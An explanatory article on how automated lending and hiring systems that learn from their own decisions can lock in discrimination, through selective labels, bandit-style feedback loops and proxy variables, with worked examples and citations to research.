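# How automated decision systems that learn from their own decisions can create and reinforce discrimination

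## What does it mean for a system to learn from its own decisions?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, a choice about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview for a job, or which street a police patrol should visit. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to predict how a new case will turn out. At first, the records usually come from decisions that people made before the system existed. Once the system is running, a growing share comes from its own decisions. These records are incomplete because, for example, a lender that refuses an applicant does not normally find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

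A system learns from its own decisions when those decisions change the data or the people that its later decisions depend on. Engineers call this a feedback loop. It can lead to discrimination because a group the system wrongly refuses also disappears from the evidence that could correct the system, so an early error may persist. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on such loops, ran their own simulations, and found that a loop can perpetuate or reinforce a bias and can sometimes reduce it.

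### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank wants to know her capacity to repay, but nobody can observe that directly, so it uses features, which are recorded facts such as her income, existing debts and credit score. A model is a formula whose numerical settings (its parameters) come from past cases. The bank's model uses her features to predict a 0.93 probability that she will repay.

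The bank needs a rule, usually a threshold, to turn that number into a decision. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, write the lender's reward as a(y − c), where a is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if she does not, and c is the cost of making the loan. A refusal earns nothing. An approval earns 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c if she defaults. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected gain from approval is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p − c. The bank therefore gains on average by approving anyone whose probability of repayment exceeds c. If c is 0.9, the bank approves the woman's loan and refuses a man with a prediction of 0.86.

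Over the following months or years, she either repays or defaults. The bank adds that outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label, to the features it recorded when she applied. Together they become a new row in the training data for the next version of the model. The bank also has the man's features, but it has no label for him because it never gave him a loan, so a model that needs labels learns nothing from his application.

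Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are visible only for accepted people. Selective labels also occur outside lending. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the example of bail, where a judge sees every defendant's criminal history but learns about reoffending only for those released before trial. In medicine, a hospital may have routine measurements for all its patients but a firm diagnosis only for those whom a doctor sent for testing.

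Lenders have long known that they can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Reject inference* is a family of methods for estimating these missing outcomes, for instance by extrapolating from accepted applicants or by giving some of them extra weight. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes these methods as popular in credit lending. The estimates still depend on what the lender has observed about the applicants it accepted.

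### Learning from every case, or only from accepted ones

The loop in the loan example exists because the decision controls which labels arrive. If a bank scored every applicant for six months but lent to all of them regardless, each application would yield an outcome whatever the model had predicted. The bank could retrain on those records and the model would change over time, yet its decisions would have no influence on what it learned. Pagan and colleagues make this point formally: where a case enters the training data independently of the decision, this type of loop does not exist. (Decisions can also change who applies, what applicants are like, or how their loans turn out, and those effects create loops of other kinds.)

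Valdrighi and colleagues use a small, deliberately extreme example to show how much difference the missing cases can make. Every applicant in it would repay. Each has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model has one parameter, θ, which can take any value from zero to a maximum of B. The lender computes the score θx and approves anyone who scores zero or more.

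If the lender could see every outcome, the best-fitting value would be θ = 0. A negative value would describe the majority better, but the set-up rules it out. At θ = 0 everyone scores zero and the lender approves everyone. Suppose instead that the lender starts with any θ above zero. The majority scores below zero, so the lender refuses them and sees outcomes only for applicants with x = +1, all of whom repay. The best fit to those records is θ = B, the largest value available. After one round of retraining, the model is as far as it can be from the value that full data would give, and the lender still refuses nine good borrowers in ten.

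Nobody in this example changes their behavior, so the whole error comes from the missing labels. The example shows how large the gap can be, but it can't be used to estimate the usual gap because real lenders use many features and start with records of both good and bad loans.

A lender can also obtain some of the missing labels through exploration, which means accepting some cases that the system would otherwise refuse in order to learn how they turn out. For example, a bank might approve a random one in fifty of the applicants who fall below its threshold, accepting that more of those loans will go bad. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kilbertus and colleagues that decision rules need some randomness of this kind to avoid worsening bias under selective labels.

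### Groups, proxies and disparities

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Even if the data leave out that trait, a model may still be able to infer it from a proxy variable, which is another recorded trait that partly reveals whether someone belongs to a protected group. For example, a postcode is a proxy for race in a city where people of different races live in different districts.

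A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions, errors or outcomes. Some are easy to measure. For example, if a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the disparity in approval rates is 15 percentage points. The bank can calculate this without knowing who would have repaid.

Other disparities depend on the missing labels. Equality of opportunity, a common standard, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay. If the bank approves 72 of those 80 in the first group and 48 in the second, good borrowers have a 90% chance of approval in one group and a 60% chance in the other. The bank cannot see this 30-point disparity because it knows who repaid only among the people it approved. In its own labelled records, every good borrower was approved,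 so the rate is 100% for both groups and the measured disparity is zero.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this always happens for equality of opportunity when a lender checks only its accepted applicants. They also examine two other standards, one comparing how many people in each group would repay and one comparing how often decisions are correct. For both, zero disparity among accepted applicants does not guarantee zero disparity in the whole population. A bank could therefore check its labelled records for fairness in good faith and still miss the problem.

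### Three ways a decision becomes a lesson

The most familiar way is periodic retraining. The lender collects outcomes for some weeks or months, refits the model on the larger or newer set of records, and starts using the new version. The US lending company Upstart wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that it updates its model throughout the year and that its training data had passed 100 million repayment events. A major update at the end of 2025 filled in some of the missing labels by matching past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere, which gave Upstart outcomes for people it "did not approve or win". Upstart reported that the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. This would be expected if the earlier model was weakest where it had no outcomes to learn from. The method still leaves out anyone whom every lender refused.

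A system that updates continuously adjusts its parameters after each case or round of cases, before it makes the next decision. This suits settings where outcomes arrive quickly, such as online recommendation, where a click takes seconds. Pagan and colleagues simulate a platform that recommends an item, records whether the user clicks, adds the result to its data and refits the model after every round. A lender has less to gain from updating after each case because the final outcome of a three-year loan takes three years to arrive, although missed payments show up earlier.

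Agent memory works without changing the model. It has become important because of language models, which are large machine-learning models that read and write text. Retraining one is expensive, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that most agents built on language models use "frozen" models, whose parameters stay fixed. Instead of retraining the model, developers can give the agent a store of notes about past cases, which it searches before it acts. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "experiential memory" for records of what an agent did and how it turned out.

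*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that learned from its own attempts at 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. It attempted each task four times. After every attempt, the agent was told whether it had succeeded, and it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into an external store. On later attempts it could search the store for rules that fitted the situation. When told only whether it had succeeded, an agent running on Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the tasks did not include deciding on loans. The experiment is still good evidence that a fixed model can change its behavior substantially by reading its own record.

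### What makes a system an agent

An agent, in the broad sense that matters for feedback loops, is a software system that makes decisions with real effects and uses the results to make later decisions. Banks and software vendors tend to use the word more narrowly, for a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as databases and email. A vendor would call a language model that summarizes bank statements an agent even if it keeps no record of what happens next and so cannot learn from its own decisions. A plain statistical credit model can learn from its decisions if the bank lets it approve loans and retrains it on the results.

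Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language-model agent that has a memory. The agent reads the woman's application, searches its notes for similar cases, and approves her. When she repays, the agent writes a note, which it will find when someone similar applies. It can also note that it refused the man, but not whether he would have repaid. The notes serve the same purpose as the credit model's training data, and both lack outcomes for refused applicants.

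One row of training data among 100 million barely changes a credit model, whereas one vivid note may change an agent's decision on the next application. Notes in ordinary language are also easier for a person to inspect and correct than a model's parameters.

However, memory alone does not create selective labels. In the experiment by Tablan and colleagues, the agent received a verdict on every task, whatever it had done. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring game that is closer to lending. In each round, a language model chose one of four candidates and learned only how that candidate performed.

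### How far lenders had handed decisions to agents by late 2026

AI of some kind was already common in credit decisions. In the survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of financial firms were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting, the work of judging whether and on what terms to lend. For agents in the vendors' sense, 29% of firms were piloting them and another 23% had moved beyond piloting. But the agent figures cover use for any purpose, and firms used AI mostly in internal operations such as software development and process automation. The survey does not measure how many loans agents decide.

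In a 2024 Bank of England survey, 55% of AI uses in UK finance involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous, The Stack reported. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on 2024 adoption findings and noted that regulators were working on an update.

More recent evidence comes mainly from the trade press, which often relays what vendors and banks report about themselves. Some of it concerns work that surrounds the lending decision. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) describes an Indiana bank whose AI agents cut the compliance review of a small-business loan application from 8–10 hours to less than one. Other reports are closer to the decision itself. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan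 memos before bankers meet to discuss them, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. In mortgages, PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that agents handle credit scoring and risk assessment as well as paperwork. One vendor's agent can issue a homebuyer's pre-approval letter from a single prompt.

These agents do not necessarily retrain themselves. Tablan and colleagues note that the models inside deployed agents are rarely, if ever, updated. An agent that scores loan applicants would learn from its own approvals if the bank gave it a memory that included repayment outcomes, or if a developer retrained the underlying model on those outcomes. A feedback loop could also arise if the agent relies on a conventional credit-scoring model that the bank already retrains on the loans it has granted.

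## How can one early mistake become permanent?

If a lender overestimates how likely a group is to repay, it lends to them, sees more defaults than it expected, and lowers its estimate. But if it underestimates the group and makes them no loans, it never sees whether they would have repaid, so its estimate stays too low.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) describes this asymmetry in bank lending. The paper warns that a model collects too little data on the people it wrongly scores below the cut-off, and may never correct the error however many outcomes it receives for everyone else. It contrasts this problem with the more common worry that lending records contain too many good outcomes and too few bad ones.

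In practice, the first error can come from bad luck in a small sample, without any prejudice. In the example where a lender ended up refusing nine good borrowers in ten, Valdrighi and colleagues chose the bad starting point themselves.

### Two neighborhoods with the same repayment rate

Suppose a lender is considering two neighborhoods, P and Q. Borrowers in both repay 85% of loans, but the lender does not know this. It estimates each neighborhood's repayment rate as the share of past loans there that borrowers repaid, and it keeps lending in a neighborhood as long as that estimate is at least 80%. It starts with 10 trial loans in P and 100 in Q.

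In P, the lender continues after 8 or more repayments and stops after 7 or fewer. The chance of exactly k repayments from n loans is C(n, k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of n. For P, this gives 19.7% for 10 repayments, 34.7% for 9 and 27.6% for 8. These add up to 82.0%, so the chance that the lender stops is 18.0%. In Q, the lender stops after 79 or fewer repayments, and the same formula gives a 6.6% chance of that.

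Suppose that, by bad luck, only seven of P's ten borrowers repay. The lender estimates a repayment rate of 70% and stops lending to P. Ten years later the estimate is still 70%, because it is based on the same ten loans. The lender also loses money this way. If a loan costs it 0.80, as its threshold implies, each loan in P would earn 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 on average. But its records show an expected loss of 0.10, so it has no reason to try lending to P again.

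In a third neighborhood, the true repayment rate is 75%, so the lender should not lend there. Even if all ten trial borrowers happen to repay, the mistake is temporary because the lender keeps lending and sees more results. If later borrowers repay at the true rate, the estimate drops below 80% after just over 40 more loans.

The figures for P and Q so far cover only the first decision. A neighborhood that passes the trial can still fail later if a run of defaults comes before its record is long enough to offset them. We can calculate that risk with a running score for each neighborhood that gains 1 with every repayment and loses 4 with every default. The estimate is at least 80% exactly when the score is zero or more. After a successful trial, P starts with a score of 0, 5 or 10 and can survive at most two defaults in a row. A typical Q starts at 25 and can survive six.

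| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 85% | 85% |
| Trial loans | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that the lender stops right after the trial | 18% | 7% |
| Chance that it ever stops, if it recalculates after every loan | 55% | 15% |

A lender that recalculates less often has fewer occasions to stop, so its figure for P would fall between 18% and 55%.

The trial loans were a fair sample in both places, and the lender applied the same rule to both. P's only disadvantage was having fewer loans. Small samples stray further from the truth in both directions, but further lending corrects only the estimates that are too high, so random errors become a systematic underestimate. Across many neighborhoods like P, trial results average 85%, the true rate. If the lender then stops lending in the 18% with the worst results, where its estimates average about 67%, and learns the true rate everywhere else,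 its estimates average about 82% overall. A lender is therefore more likely to lock out a group if it has few records on that group, whether because the group is small or because it is new to the bank.

The risk also depends on how far the true repayment rate is above the cut-off. If P truly repaid 95% of loans, the chance of seven or fewer repayments in ten would be only about 1%. Jiang and colleagues prove a more general result about a subgroup that makes up a tenth of applicants and shares no features with the rest, so the model can't learn about it from other people's outcomes. They measure the subgroup's distance above the cut-off in units of the random noise in outcomes. If that distance is no more than 1/√n, where n is the number of initial records from the subgroup, there is a fixed chance that the model never receives another outcome from it. This limit is 0.32 units with 10 records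 and 0.10 with 100.

### Repeated choice as a bandit problem

Researchers study this situation as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, each with its own unknown average payoff. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. For the lender deciding about P, the two arms are lending, whose payoff is uncertain, and refusing, which always pays zero.

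Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with choosing the best arm every time. Average regret per round shrinks toward zero if the player eventually finds the best arm. But if the player settles permanently on a worse one, regret grows by the same expected amount every round, which is called linear regret.

The greedy rule is to choose whichever option has the best record so far. A lender follows this rule when it approves every applicant above its threshold and none below. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has a two-option example in which the greedy rule gets stuck on the worse option with probability 1/4. This can happen if, for instance, one option always yields 0.50, while the other yields 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. The player tries each option once. If the better option happens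 to yield 0, the player never tries it again. The cause is partial feedback, since the player sees only the result of the option it chooses. If it could see every option's result in every round, the same rule would soon find the better one.

More trials at the start do not necessarily make such accidents negligible. The traditional argument for the failure of the greedy rule supposes that every trial of the better option goes wrong, which quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of trials grows. The chance that all ten trial loans in P default is about six in a billion. But the lender can stop lending in P after a much less extreme record, as the 18% figure shows. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proof that failure is much more likely than the traditional argument implies. The proof also covers players who are mildly optimistic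 or pessimistic about what they have seen. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes some chance of permanent failure as typical of basic bandit problems.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies when the greedy rule can get stuck. It defines a decoy as a false account of the payoffs that is right about one option's payoff but wrongly ranks that option best. A player who believes the decoy keeps choosing that option and keeps receiving the payoff the decoy predicts. The belief that P repays 70% of loans is a decoy because it makes refusal look best, and refusal pays zero whether the true rate is 70% or 85%.

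Slivkins and colleagues prove that when the list of possible accounts is finite, the greedy rule succeeds in the long run if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, the rule can get stuck forever. They prove only that the chance of this is above zero, so it may be very small.

### Komiyama and Noda's hiring market

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) applies the bandit framework to hiring. In its model, firms arrive one after another, and each hires one worker from a fresh pool of candidates. A firm can see each candidate's group and characteristics, such as exam results or reference letters, but it learns a worker's skill only after hiring. Firms share their records of past hires and use them to fit a separate formula for each group that predicts skill, because the same letter or grade may mean different things for different groups. Each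 firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

The firms have no prejudice and want only the most skilled worker. The groups actually have the same spread of characteristics and the same link between characteristics and skill. Komiyama and Noda accept that this is unrealistic, but they assume it so that any difference in how firms treat the groups must come from the learning process.

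In the simplest version, each candidate has one characteristic, x, and skill equals θx plus random noise. The firms do not know θ and estimate it for each group from an initial phase in which they must hire from both. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the firms' estimate of θ for the minority may come out close to zero. The firms will then predict near-zero skill for every minority candidate, however high the person's x. Komiyama and Noda call it perpetual underestimation when no firm hires from the group again after the initial phase.

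Whether an early mistake becomes permanent depends heavily on which candidates compete for each job. Komiyama and Noda prove that with one candidate from each group in every round, the market recovers in the long run. Occasionally the majority candidate is weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate despite the low prediction, and the record of that hire improves the estimate for the minority group.

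The size of the pool matters a lot. The simulations draw x from a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts about 1 candidate in 15 below zero. If the minority's estimated θ were exactly zero, a firm choosing between one candidate from each group would hire the minority candidate about once in 15 rounds. With ten majority candidates in the pool, it would do so only if all ten had an x below zero, which would happen about twice in a trillion rounds.

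Their theorem on unbalanced populations applies when each pool has one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates, where N is the number of firms. As N grows, the probability of perpetual underestimation falls very slowly, if at all, and the skill that firms lose by overlooking good candidates grows almost in proportion to N. The logarithm appears because each majority candidate has an even chance of being above average, so a pool with ten of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing nobody above average. If 1,000 firms hire in turn, there is a 38% chance that none of them sees such a pool, and so none has an obvious reason to try the minority candidate.

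The journal version, *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2024), states that even a "marginal imbalance" frequently leads to perpetual underestimation. The phrase is fair about how slowly log₂ N grows, since a market of a million firms needs only 20 majority candidates per pool, but it is misleading about real applicant pools, where ten or twenty majority candidates to one minority candidate is a lopsided ratio. Komiyama and Noda also simulated some milder cases. With two minority candidates per pool, perpetual underestimation was rare when there were two majority candidates and became more frequent as that number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

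A small group can thus be at a disadvantage for two reasons. Like P, it may start with fewer records. In a hiring market, its members also face more competitors for each job, so an underestimated candidate is less likely to be the best available. The second problem is weaker in lending, because a bank with enough money can approve everyone above its threshold.

### Temporary remedies

Komiyama and Noda propose paying firms to hire from the underestimated group until the records are good enough. For each candidate, the government estimates the highest skill still plausible given the data, known as the upper confidence bound. It offers a subsidy equal to the gap between that figure and the firm's prediction. The subsidy is large for a group with few past hires and shrinks as records accumulate.

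On its own, this subsidy never quite ends, and its total cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms. Komiyama and Noda therefore suggest a hybrid, in which the government stops paying once the uncertainty is small compared with the natural variation among candidates. From then on, that variation leads firms to hire enough minority workers to correct the remaining errors. The total cost then hardly grows with the number of firms.

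The other remedy is the Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something about them that was not in their applications. An underestimated candidate can then win the job by interviewing well, which gives all firms a new record to learn from.

When the majority pool is large, the second-best majority candidate is often more skilled than the best minority candidate but cannot be a finalist under the rule. The resulting loss continues even after firms have learned to judge both groups correctly. In the simulations, using the rule for 100 rounds and then dropping it reduced the loss and made hiring fairer.

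The case for ending these policies depends on the groups actually being equal. Komiyama and Noda point out that if the groups really differed, fairness and efficiency would often conflict, and better data alone would not be enough to decide what firms should do.

### People make the same mistake

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, tested whether people form false beliefs about groups in this way. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose someone from one of four invented groups to help with a small business, and earned one cent if that person helped. Members of all four groups helped 90% of the time.

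Bai and colleagues first simulated the game with Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Unlike the greedy rule, this method explores. The initial estimate is that every group will help half the time. After one success, the estimate for the chosen group rises to 67%, and after two to 75%, while the others stay at 50%. Because most encounters go well, the simulated player usually finds a satisfactory group early and has little reason to learn about the rest.

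Human players behaved similarly. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,005 participants, those who chose for themselves picked their favorite group about 20 times on average and their least favorite about 6 times. They then estimated that the favorite helped 84% of the time and the least favorite 52%, a gap of 32 percentage points. Participants whom the program paired with groups at random reported a gap of 22 points, which suggests that choosing added about 10 points to the difference people perceived. In the first experiment, with about 50 people in each of these conditions, the extra gap was 27 points, so the effect seems real but the first estimate was probably too large.

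The researchers also showed some participants another player's exact sequence of choices and results. These participants made no choices of their own, yet they reported a gap of 35 points. The lopsided sample was therefore enough to create the false belief, even without a sense of control.

The false belief also did the players in Toma City no harm, since their favorite group was as good as any other, so they had no incentive to discover their error. In Komiyama and Noda's market, by contrast, firms would gain from discovering their error, because they miss out on skilled workers by ignoring the minority.

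*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) later turned the game into a hiring task with 20 real occupations, including doctor, lawyer and childcare aide. Among the 1,310 participants, those who made the choices themselves gave different groups different kinds of work more often than random assignment did. They also came to see larger differences between the groups in competence and trustworthiness. Participants applied their experience to similar jobs. For example, someone who had found that one invented group made good custodians might then recommend its members as dishwashers.

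The researchers then changed how much players expected to give up by trying an unfamiliar group. In an experiment with 807 people, they paid some participants a bonus for diverse choices, lowered the success rate for others, and made two of the groups unavailable most of the time for a third set. All three changes led people to spread their choices more evenly and to see smaller differences between the groups, although beliefs changed less than choices did. This is good evidence that what players expect to give up by exploring drives the result in the game. However, the participants were online workers judging invented groups, and Bai and colleagues caution that professional recruiters may behave differently. Wu and colleagues have since given a similar hiring game to language models.

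### When the early error corrects itself

Whether an early disadvantage lasts depends partly on the kind of information a job reveals about a worker. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) studies an employer who can give a task to one of two workers, A or B. Either may be highly productive, but A is very slightly more likely to be, so the employer tries A first.

In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, occasional large successes stand out. If A goes long enough without one, the employer's opinion of A gradually falls to match its opinion of B, and from then on it treats them equally. The closer the two opinions were at the start, the sooner this happens. In other jobs, such as flying a plane, rare failures stand out. Each day without one improves the employer's opinion of A, so B gets a chance only if A fails.

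The resulting gap can be large. Suppose both workers have almost exactly a 50% chance of being highly productive and failures become apparent almost at once. A keeps the job in half of all cases. B gets to try in the other half and succeeds in half of those, so B keeps the job in a quarter of all cases. Bardhi and colleagues find that the gap grows as jobs become scarcer and that letting wages adjust does not remove it.

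Lending resembles the second kind of job, since a default attracts much more notice than a loan that is going well. But the employer in this model never holds a false belief about B. The gap arises because the employer has only one task to give out, so the model applies best to a lender with limited funds.

In a shared market, a few optimists can also correct an underestimate by trying the option that others avoid. Banihashem and colleagues show that even a small fraction of sufficiently optimistic players greatly reduces the losses, because everyone else sees the results of their choices. A single competitor willing to lend in P could likewise reduce other lenders' losses if they could see its repayment records.

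Variation among applicants can also correct a mistake, and it is probably the most important source of correction for credit models, which score individuals rather than neighborhoods. Suppose a bank's model mistakenly subtracts 15 percentage points from the predicted repayment rate of everyone in P. An applicant from P with a high income and a true repayment probability of 97% still scores 82% and gets a loan. Such borrowers repay more often than the model predicted. Because the model applies the same penalty to everyone in P, retraining on these borrowers' repayment records reduces it for poorer applicants too. If nobody in P has an income high enough to overcome the penalty, this correction never starts.

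Whether an early mistake becomes permanent also depends on the form of the model. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule succeeds when applicants are varied enough and the payoff follows a linear formula, in which each feature has one fixed weight. If the lender can assume only that similar applicants have similar outcomes, the greedy rule fails in almost all cases. A more flexible credit model might therefore correct its underestimate of wealthy applicants from P but keep refusing the poorer ones.

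## How can a system discriminate against a group it is never told about?

The lender that stopped lending in neighborhood P after ten trial loans never recorded anyone's race, sex or religion. Suppose that 140 of the 200 applicants from P in a year belong to a protected group, G, compared with 400 of the 2,000 applicants from Q. The lender refuses everyone in P and approves everyone in Q.

| | Group G | Everyone else |
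|---|---|---|
| Applicants from P, all refused | 140 | 60 |
| Applicants from Q, all approved | 400 | 1,600 |
| Approval rate | 74% | 96% |

Dividing 74% by 96% gives about 0.77, which fair-lending specialists call the adverse impact ratio. Both groups repay 85% of loans, so the gap does not reflect a difference in risk. The lender misjudges neighborhood P, which harms the 60 other applicants there as much as the 140 from G. This mistake creates a disparity between groups because neighborhood is a proxy variable for G.

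The lender could also, by bad luck, have refused only Q. It would then have approved 26% of G and 4% of everyone else. But P was more at risk because it had only a tenth as many trial loans as Q. Right after the trial, the chance that the lender refuses only P is about 17%, compared with 5% for only Q.

Disparities in real systems sometimes run in an unexpected direction. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform whose algorithm left out race and gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that the algorithm priced them relatively favorably. Profits on granted loans cannot show how the platform treated the applicants it refused.

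### Deleting the protected trait

Leaving the protected trait out of a model is called fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) summarizes the research view that this is generally not enough. Sometimes a single proxy, such as a first name on a résumé, reveals the trait. In other cases a combination of proxies reveals it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history.

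Traits that look harmless on their own can reveal a person's group when combined. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe a boys' school that began admitting girls. If it has 1,000 graduates from before the change and 3,000 from after it, and half of the later graduates are women, then a graduate we know nothing else about has a 62.5% chance of being a man. Age alone reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a graduate old enough to have left before the change is certainly a man. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, needs only two questions to identify these men, one about school and one about age.

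Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a similar combination in a German credit dataset, where no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. They explain a decision by finding a minimal set of the applicant's traits that guarantees it. For one invented applicant, whom the model rates a good risk, that set includes being single and wanting a car loan. The set leaves out gender, but only men in the data can match it. Sonna and Grastien prove that wherever such a proxy exists, a rule that uses gender and a rule that does not can treat every real applicant identically. Checking whether a rule mentions gender therefore cannot settle whether it discriminates. Their method depends on knowing which combinations of traits occur in reality, and this dataset does not show all of them, since single women outside it do buy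 cars.

The more variables a system has, the more combinations it can find that reveal a protected trait. *Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) simulated a mortgage lender whose model learned from 2,000 borrowers, using more than 40 variables for each but not race. On another 2,000 borrowers, the model still predicted higher risk for minority applicants overall. Gillis argues that such models can recover a protected trait better than classic proxies such as zip codes do, so banning those proxies would not stop them. The gap in predicted risk does not by itself show that the model reconstructed race, because a larger share of the white borrowers in the simulation were low-risk.

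Training pushes a model to reconstruct a group only if doing so helps the model fit its records. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well a variable reveals the group, from proxy use, which is how much the variable affects the model's predictions. In our example, everyone repays equally well, so using neighborhood would not help the model fit complete data, but it does help the model fit the records from the unlucky trial. If the lender then deletes neighborhood from the data, a flexible model may use something else the three defaulters had in common, such as a large local employer, and refuse many of the same people.

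### What retraining adds

Suppose the lender retrains every year on all its records and keeps lending to everyone in Q. After five years it has 10,100 loans from Q and the same ten from P. P's share of the training data has fallen from 9% to 0.1%.

The thousands of loans in Q let the model learn in detail how income, debts and job history affect repayment. The ten loans in P are too few for this, since splitting them by income would leave about five in each group. A model that treats the neighborhoods separately will therefore score applicants from Q on their finances and applicants from P mainly on their address.

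Some models avoid this by pulling estimates based on few records toward the overall average. If the lender counted that average as 20 extra loans, 85% of them repaid, its estimate for P would be (7 + 17)/30, or exactly 80%, and it would keep lending. This works here because P actually resembles Q.

Retraining also no longer tests whether the proxy is useful. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes a common approach in which the lender trains and evaluates its model only on people whose outcomes it knows. All the new outcomes come from Q, so the lender can't find out that a prediction about P was wrong. Filling in the missing outcomes by extrapolation could make the problem worse, because the lender would give each refused applicant from P a 70% chance of repaying, and the next model would learn from 200 extra rows that repeat the mistake.

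Even a check designed to catch discrimination can rely on the same records. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and others about how US lenders test for discrimination. At one institution, staff compared a model's predictions for each protected group with that group's historical default rate. If the model did not widen the gap, they considered the risk low.

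Our lender would pass. Suppose its trial borrowers included members of G in the same proportions as its applicants, and defaults in each neighborhood fell evenly across the groups. The records would then show default rates of about 19% for G and 16% for everyone else. The model would predict those rates for this year's applicants, although the true rate is 15% for both groups.

A review of the model's variables may not stay valid for long, either. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, points out that when many variables are correlated, the selection of variables for a model can be unstable. After a lender clears one version of its model, the next version may rely on different proxies.

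### Proxies that predict for a real reason

Income often differs between groups, so it partly indicates which group a person belongs to. It also affects whether people can afford their repayments. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) sets out a US Federal Reserve definition under which a variable is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome entirely through its association with the group. If high earners repay more often than low earners in the same group, income is not a proxy by this definition, however closely it tracks group membership.

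Weerts and colleagues discuss a similar distinction made by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so a car insurer's model might use part-time work as a stand-in for being female. Prince and Schwarcz would call this proxy discrimination. They would not apply the term to a hiring model that scores applicants' vocabulary because it reflects education, even if the model disadvantages religious applicants because more educated people are less often religious.

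Neither definition deals well with an error created by the loop. In the lender's records, people in P default twice as often as people in Q, and this could be true both inside and outside G. Neighborhood would then seem to predict repayment independently of membership in G, and the Federal Reserve's definition would clear it, even though neighborhood does not actually predict repayment.

People also disagree about whether it can be unfair to use a variable that does help predict the outcome. For instance, lenders generally accept credit scores, even though average scores differ between groups. In the 2022 article, Gillis warns that restricting models to an approved list of variables would greatly reduce their accuracy and could entrench disadvantage. But she also describes how accurate variables can reproduce existing inequality in loan prices, and how a more flexible model can widen the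 resulting gaps.

Poor measurement may also explain some of a variable's apparent power. Gillis notes that a credit score that counts mortgage payments but ignores rent may underrate groups that rent more often. Adding rent records could narrow the gap between groups and improve the prediction.

Accurate predictions can still be unfair if a system is built to predict the wrong thing. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live farther from work, they will score worse even if they do the job better. Distance from work does predict lateness, so the unfairness comes from the employer's choice of what to predict.

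Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a partial solution to the dispute. If two models are equally accurate, the lender should use the one whose variables reveal less about protected groups overall. If their accuracy differs, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how much a model may reveal about those groups.

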